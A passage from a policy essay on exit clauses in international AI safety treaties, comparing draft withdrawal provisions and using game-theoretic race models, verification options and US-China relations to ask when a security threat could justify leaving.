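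By this calculation, a 12-month wait is too long if outsiders are the main worry, because an outsider that built its data centre in four months could train AI for eight more before a departing member was free to respond. But Finke considers only what the departing state needs. The remaining states want a long notice period, because a departing member already has data centres and could exceed the cap on its first day outside. Four months would give them little time to negotiate with it or prepare for the consequences. Finke also notes that the figure would have to change if construction became faster, or if members could reliably monitor or prevent an outsider's build-up.

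Finke rates several ways of relaxing or ending an AI treaty on four criteria. Accuracy is how well the condition for doing so captures whether the dangers of AI have been dealt with, and verifiability is how clearly everyone can tell that the condition has been met. The other two criteria are how much sovereignty members keep and how well similar conditions have worked before. The ratings are his own judgements.

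| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in making AI safe | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

An extraordinary-events clause scores poorly on accuracy, which Finke considers the most important criterion, and well only on sovereignty, which he ranks second. The low mark for accuracy is a little unfair, since the clause is meant to protect a threatened member, not to measure whether AI has become safe. The low mark for verifiability is more damaging, because if nobody can establish whether the events happened, the other members cannot tell whether a state invoked the clause out of fear or ambition.

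### When no outsider can catch up

Finke includes the clause largely because an outsider might catch up, and he would leave it out if none could. He points to disputes over withdrawals from nuclear treaties and to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which five powers limited their warships.

The naval treaty is weak support for dropping the clause, because it provided for changes in security. A party that thought its security needs had materially changed could call a conference to reconsider the limits, and a party at war could suspend most of them after giving notice. Any party could also end the treaty on two years' notice once its first term was over, as Japan did.

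Whether an outsider could catch up is disputed. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the institute's draft, argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could hold back countries that refused to join. If so, Finke's main reason for an exit clause disappears and Finke would drop the clause, yet the institute's draft keeps one.

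| | MIRI draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, possibly extended by two |
| Reason for leaving | Extraordinary events, as the state judges them | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | Four months |
| The departing state's chips | Surrendered or disabled | Kept |
| After departure | Protective action remains possible | No special rule |
| If no outsider can catch up | Clause stays | No clause |

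Finke's design is better at keeping governments willing to join and comply, while the institute's is better at preventing a departure from starting a race. Finke's is also easier to abuse, because a member that wanted to develop stronger AI could cite almost any foreign data centre as its extraordinary event and leave four months later with its chips.

Both proposals treat a security threat mainly as a reason for one state to leave, but the members could also respond together, as under the naval treaty's conference clause. If an outsider began to catch up, members could meet the threat by raising the cap for everyone by a limited amount, while all remaining subject to inspection. Finke already expects members to raise the cap in stages as AI becomes safer. In the institute's draft, the head of the technical body could change important limits in an emergency for up to thirty days without the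 Executive Council's approval. Lasting changes would need both American and Chinese consent, so if either country saw the other as the threat, it could not count on getting a lasting change.

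## Can a security threshold justify setting aside AI safety cooperation?

An exit clause can make it lawful for a state to leave an AI agreement, but it does not show that leaving is wise or right. If governments move from political promises to binding limits on AI, one that wants to escape them will probably argue as follows:

1. A rival may gain a decisive lead in AI and dominate other states.
2. The safety arrangement slows us more than it slows the rival, or the rival is cheating.
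3. Our survival outranks our commitments.
4. So we may set the arrangement aside.

Parts of this argument are already common in Washington. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI with general human-level abilities (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in AI development because "the Chinese won't pause", according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank.

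The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that leaving would make the state safer. If it would not, the threat is not a reason to leave, however serious it is.

### A limit on AI may protect the state that accepts it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage. They argue that a race to build it would then be extremely dangerous for the racers. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The builder might lose control of a system that could, by assumption, defeat the armies of great powers. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's courts and legislature.

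Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control becomes more likely if the racers' own assumptions are correct, though they do not estimate how likely it is. They reason that a lead that large would probably require extremely fast progress, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system.

An agreement that prevents such a race therefore protects its members' security, so they have a security interest in staying as well as in leaving. Suppose a government assigns a harm of 60 to domination by a rival and 100 to a shared catastrophe, such as losing control of AI, and assumes that at most one of these can happen. If it stays in the agreement, it faces a 20% chance of domination and a 5% chance of catastrophe, an expected harm of 0.20 × 60 + 0.05 × 100 = 17. Leaving lets it develop AI faster and cuts the chance of domination to 10%, which contributes an expected harm of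 6. Leaving is therefore worse for the state itself if it raises the chance of catastrophe above 11%.

Both dangers pass the combined test from the earlier example, which required a harm of at least 50 and an expected harm of at least 5. A government that applied the test only to the danger from its rival would conclude that it may leave, and would overlook the other danger.

The result changes with the rival's behaviour:

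| Situation | Expected harm of staying | Chance of domination after leaving | Leaving is worse if the chance of catastrophe exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival stays in the arrangement | 17 | 10% | 11% |
| The rival leaves too | 17 | 20% | 5% |
| The rival is already cheating | 30 | 20% | 18% |

If the rival leaves too, the state gains no advantage and the chance of domination remains 20%. Leaving is then worse than staying if it makes catastrophe even slightly more likely, and a race between two states almost certainly would. The last row assumes that the rival's cheating has already raised the risks of staying to 30% for domination and 12% for catastrophe. Leaving is much easier to justify in that case because the arrangement no longer provides much protection.

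Published guesses about the danger fall close to these limits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) draws on surveys of AI researchers to put the chance that racing ends in catastrophe at 15%. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper about verifying agreements with devices built into AI chips, uses 10%. At either figure, leaving is a mistake if the rival leaves too. If the rival stays, the limit is 11%, so the answer depends on which guess the government believes.

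The limit also depends on how the government values each outcome. If it thinks domination is as bad as catastrophe, the 11% rises to 15%. If it also counts the harm a catastrophe would do to other countries, and this doubles the total to 200, the limit falls to 8%. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. This more extreme view implies that no reduction in the chance of domination could justify any added risk of extinction.

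The best reply comes from one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned only with its survival would go ahead. But a working agreement would lower the chance that China develops superintelligence, and if that chance fell below 10%, the same state should hold back. The reply therefore succeeds only if the agreement does not restrain the rival, which is what the argument's second premise claims.

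### Would a rival hold back?

Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a game in which each state either holds back or races. Each gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, since each state wants to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will.

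This hopeful result depends on racing alone being worth little to a state. If it were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would cooperate. If it were worth 12, racing would be better however trustworthy the rival was, which is a prisoner's dilemma. So the race argument is strongest for someone who thinks the first state to build superintelligence would both dominate the world and keep control of the system. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to doubt this, but they have not shown that the gain is as low as 2.

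An influential early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave less reason for hope. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that each competitor in the model can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to do the same.

Roussel and colleagues change this picture by allowing a catastrophe to be worse than losing to a rival. States in their model either race or pause to make their AI as safe as possible. Depending on the size of the catastrophe, the winner's advantage and the gap between the two states, one of four things happens:

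- Both pause, because the catastrophe would be so bad that racing isn't worth it.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would prefer a joint pause, but each worries that the other will cheat.
- The leader pauses while the state behind it races.

In the last case, the leader does better by pausing although it knows that its rival is racing, because it has a good chance of winning even at the slower, safer pace. This weakens the race argument, since a rival's refusal to slow down does not always give a state that is well ahead a reason to speed up.

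In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms race when the danger is low, but racing forever is no longer in their interest when it is high. At levels in between, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

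Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, knowing more about a rival's progress can increase the danger. The results probably differ because competitors in the Armstrong model choose their safety level only once, so they cannot respond to what they later see. Real governments can respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide for an agreement meant to last years.

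These models show that restraint can be in a state's own interest, but they don't show whether it is now. They also simplify heavily. For example, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that it assumes two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate, although companies and smaller states might also take part in a real race.

### Each departure gives the other side a reason to leave

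If the United States withdrew from a limit on AI training because China might gain a decisive lead, an American lead would become more likely. China could then give the same reason for withdrawing, and the United States could treat China's withdrawal as proof that its own was justified. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) describes a similar pattern in American chip controls and Chinese curbs on critical minerals.

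The customary defence of necessity partly guards against this, since a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the emergency. That would exclude a state whose own secret training run had prompted its rival to race. The state could still invoke a supreme-interests clause, which contains no such bar. Drafters could add one, for example by barring a member from citing a rival's response to the member's own breach as the extraordinary event.

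The state that breaks an AI safety agreement first is responsible for what follows, and its victim must be free to respond, as a defender of the race argument will say. General treaty law already lets a party suspend a treaty after another party's serious breach. This justifies responding to a breach that has happened, but not to a lead that a rival might gain while keeping its word. The victim must also know who broke the agreement first. If both sides train their most capable systems in secret, each may sincerely believe that the other did.

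A low threshold for leaving a treaty can do harm even if no state invokes it. Suppose racing alone is worth 9 in Katzke and Futerman's game. Each state then needs to be more than 50% confident that the other will hold back before it will do the same. If the treaty lets either side leave whenever it feels alarmed, that rule alone could reduce their confidence below 50%, and both would race although neither wanted to.

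### Who estimates the threat?

People who estimate a rival's progress often have a stake in the estimate. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which would also help Meta compete with Chinese companies. Military and intelligence agencies can win larger budgets by describing a larger threat, as the US Air Force's high estimates of Soviet missiles suggested. Outsiders find such claims hard to check because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and measurements of its capabilities are often wrong.

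People who want to slow AI development can also stand to gain from it. In September 2026, several heads of American AI companies supported slower development, and Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

One reply is that the parties with a stake in an estimate usually know the most. A government that ignored its own agencies and AI companies would have little evidence left and might miss a real threat, as the CIA did when it expected the first Soviet atomic bomb four years later than it came. So a stake in the answer is a reason to check an estimate rather than dismiss it.

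A government can check AI development more easily at home than abroad. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) discusses a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place independent evaluators inside AI companies with access to their models and records. These evaluators could tell the American government how fast its own companies were moving, but not what was happening in a Chinese laboratory, unless China admitted evaluators too.

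Accurate figures can support different conclusions. Before the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* estimated that China was eight months behind the United States in AI and expected it to produce about 2% as much AI computing power that year as American firms. Both figures can be true, because Chinese companies also buy, rent and smuggle American chips. The eight-month gap makes the threat look close, but the 2% figure is a reason to think the United States could slow China by enforcing its chip controls, without leaving a safety arrangement.

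### Doubts that China would comply

McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, thinks that China is very unlikely to accept limits that stop it catching up, that nobody could verify such limits, and that China would probably break them. At the two countries' AI talks in 2024, he writes, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He also reports that leading Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and think that concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a similar view in Beijing. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," a Chinese counterpart answered when the nuclear cooperation that followed the Cuban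 Missile Crisis came up.

China also rejected the American companies' calls for slower development in September 2026, which its foreign ministry called "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer think this position may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic danger in their own models. The Center for American Progress argues that an agreement needs only self-interest, not trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power, and an AI system that escaped human control could threaten its rule even if an American company had built it. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

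McGuire's evidence is good reason to expect China to resist a limit that would keep it in second place. It is weaker evidence that China would break a limit that bound both countries equally and that each could check. China agreed in 2024 that humans would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. McGuire thought nuclear weapons were probably the only case in which both governments would give up the advantages of AI, but the vague understanding Bessent described in November 2026 also covers other military decisions.

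General distrust is also a better reason not to sign an agreement than to leave one. If the United States already suspected China when it signed, the same suspicion cannot be the new threat that justifies leaving. The United States would need evidence that China was cheating.

Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, have similar doubts about China's motives but seek a deal. They argue that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently second, so the United States should be ready to use the threat of "throttling" to get one that slows both countries. The obvious way to throttle China is to restrict trade, above all by cutting off advanced chips. McGuire also favours pressure, but he wants the United States to expand its lead first, perhaps to eighteen months or two years, and expects China to negotiate once it feels threatened enough.

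Either country could put pressure on the other, though. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writes that China's controls on rare earths pushed the Trump administration towards a technology truce. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* describes China as less vulnerable to American tariffs than before and willing to withhold critical minerals. The threat also has to be credible, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) expects American policy to end up between making deals with China and strictly enforcing its own controls. Restrictions meant as a bargaining chip would also be hard to defend under the GATT's security exception.

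It is also unclear how a country responds to falling further behind. In Roussel and colleagues' model, nearly equal rivals are the most tempted to race, which supports McGuire's wish to widen the gap. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A game played by individuals is weak evidence about governments, but it somewhat supports Goldstein and Salib's view that a deal must offer China more than permanent second place.

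### Could a smaller step meet the threat?

A state may depart from a commitment only as far as the threat requires, so it should first consider measures that leave the arrangement in place. The most useful is better verification, because it directly addresses the fear of cheating. The paper on hardware guarantees assumes that states value winning the race at no more than 1.5 times the value of continued cooperation. Suppose that racing carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and that losing is worth nothing. Cheating is then worthwhile only if *p* × 0.9 × 1.5 is greater than 1, the value of continued cooperation, where *p* is the chance of winning. This requires *p* to be above about 74%. Fast detection lowers the cheat's chance of winning because the other side can respond sooner.

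Inspections can also reveal military secrets, a common reason arms control fails. Katzke and Futerman think this would be less of a problem for superintelligence than for AI in general, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and be separate from ordinary civilian uses. Satellites can detect a data centre being built but not what its chips are doing, and AI companies use the same chips to serve customers and to develop stronger models. Katzke and Futerman also warn that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. McGuire's claim that verification is impossible seems too strong, but Leicht and Singer are right that the science is at an early stage.

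If verification reveals cheating, the other side can respond without leaving the treaty. For example, if a rival trained a system with twice the permitted computing power, the treaty could let the injured state do the same, under inspection, until the rival returned to the limit. This would remove the rival's advantage and give it a reason to stop. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports the general idea, since the threat of future racing can give firms a reason to hold back now. But two oversized training runs are more dangerous than one, so such reciprocal suspension suits limits with a wide safety margin.

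A treaty with conditional limits gives its members less reason to leave. The Existential Risk Observatory proposes a treaty under which AI projects above a certain size would undergo audits, and an international network of safety institutes could pause them if the risks became unacceptable. Until a pause, the treaty would slow its members only a little. But if the institutes ordered one, the most capable systems would probably be close to a breakthrough, and members would be most tempted to leave.

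The best reply is that there may be no time for smaller steps. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies competition between companies using a scenario in which AI goes from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three. A state that discovered cheating at the halfway point could not wait for a year of talks, or even for the four months' notice that Finke proposes. This is a strong reason to agree on responses in advance and let states use them quickly. It is a weaker reason to leave the agreement, because a state that started racing with three months left might not catch up, and it would be developing AI at the most dangerous time.

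### Which arrangements could a threat displace?

A security threat could hardly ever justify dropping a channel for reporting AI incidents, because the channel does not slow anyone's research and giving it up would not help a state catch up. A government might withhold a report that would expose a weakness in its defences, but that is no reason to close the channel. The same reasoning applies to the Center for American Progress's proposal that both countries publish their research on keeping AI under control. The Center argues that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese developers could then make their own systems safer. Governments sometimes cut off contact to make a political point, which is unrelated to survival.

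Setting aside joint testing is somewhat easier to justify, because tests take time and a foreign tester might learn how a military system works. A serious threat could justify excluding a particular system or keeping some results secret, but it would seldom justify abandoning the testing of commercial models.

Hard limits on training or computing power are the easiest commitments to justify setting aside, because they do hold a state back. The argument for leaving would be strongest if a rival was cheating and close to a decisive lead, and no smaller response would work. But these limits may also provide most of the protection. In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring each to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, lowers this to 53.6%. A common rule that slows all of them lowers it to 4.1%. These figures come from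 a hypothetical scenario about companies, not evidence about states, but the difference between safety work and a speed limit is very large. Gan criticizes the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 because the six American companies in it accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on how fast they develop AI.

Hard limits are also what governments are least likely to agree on. Shortly before the September summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but thought cooperation on the worst dangers was possible. If governments do accept limits, they should put them in a separate treaty from incident reporting and testing. A government that left a combined treaty to escape the limits would normally also lose the channel it needed to warn its rival of an accident.
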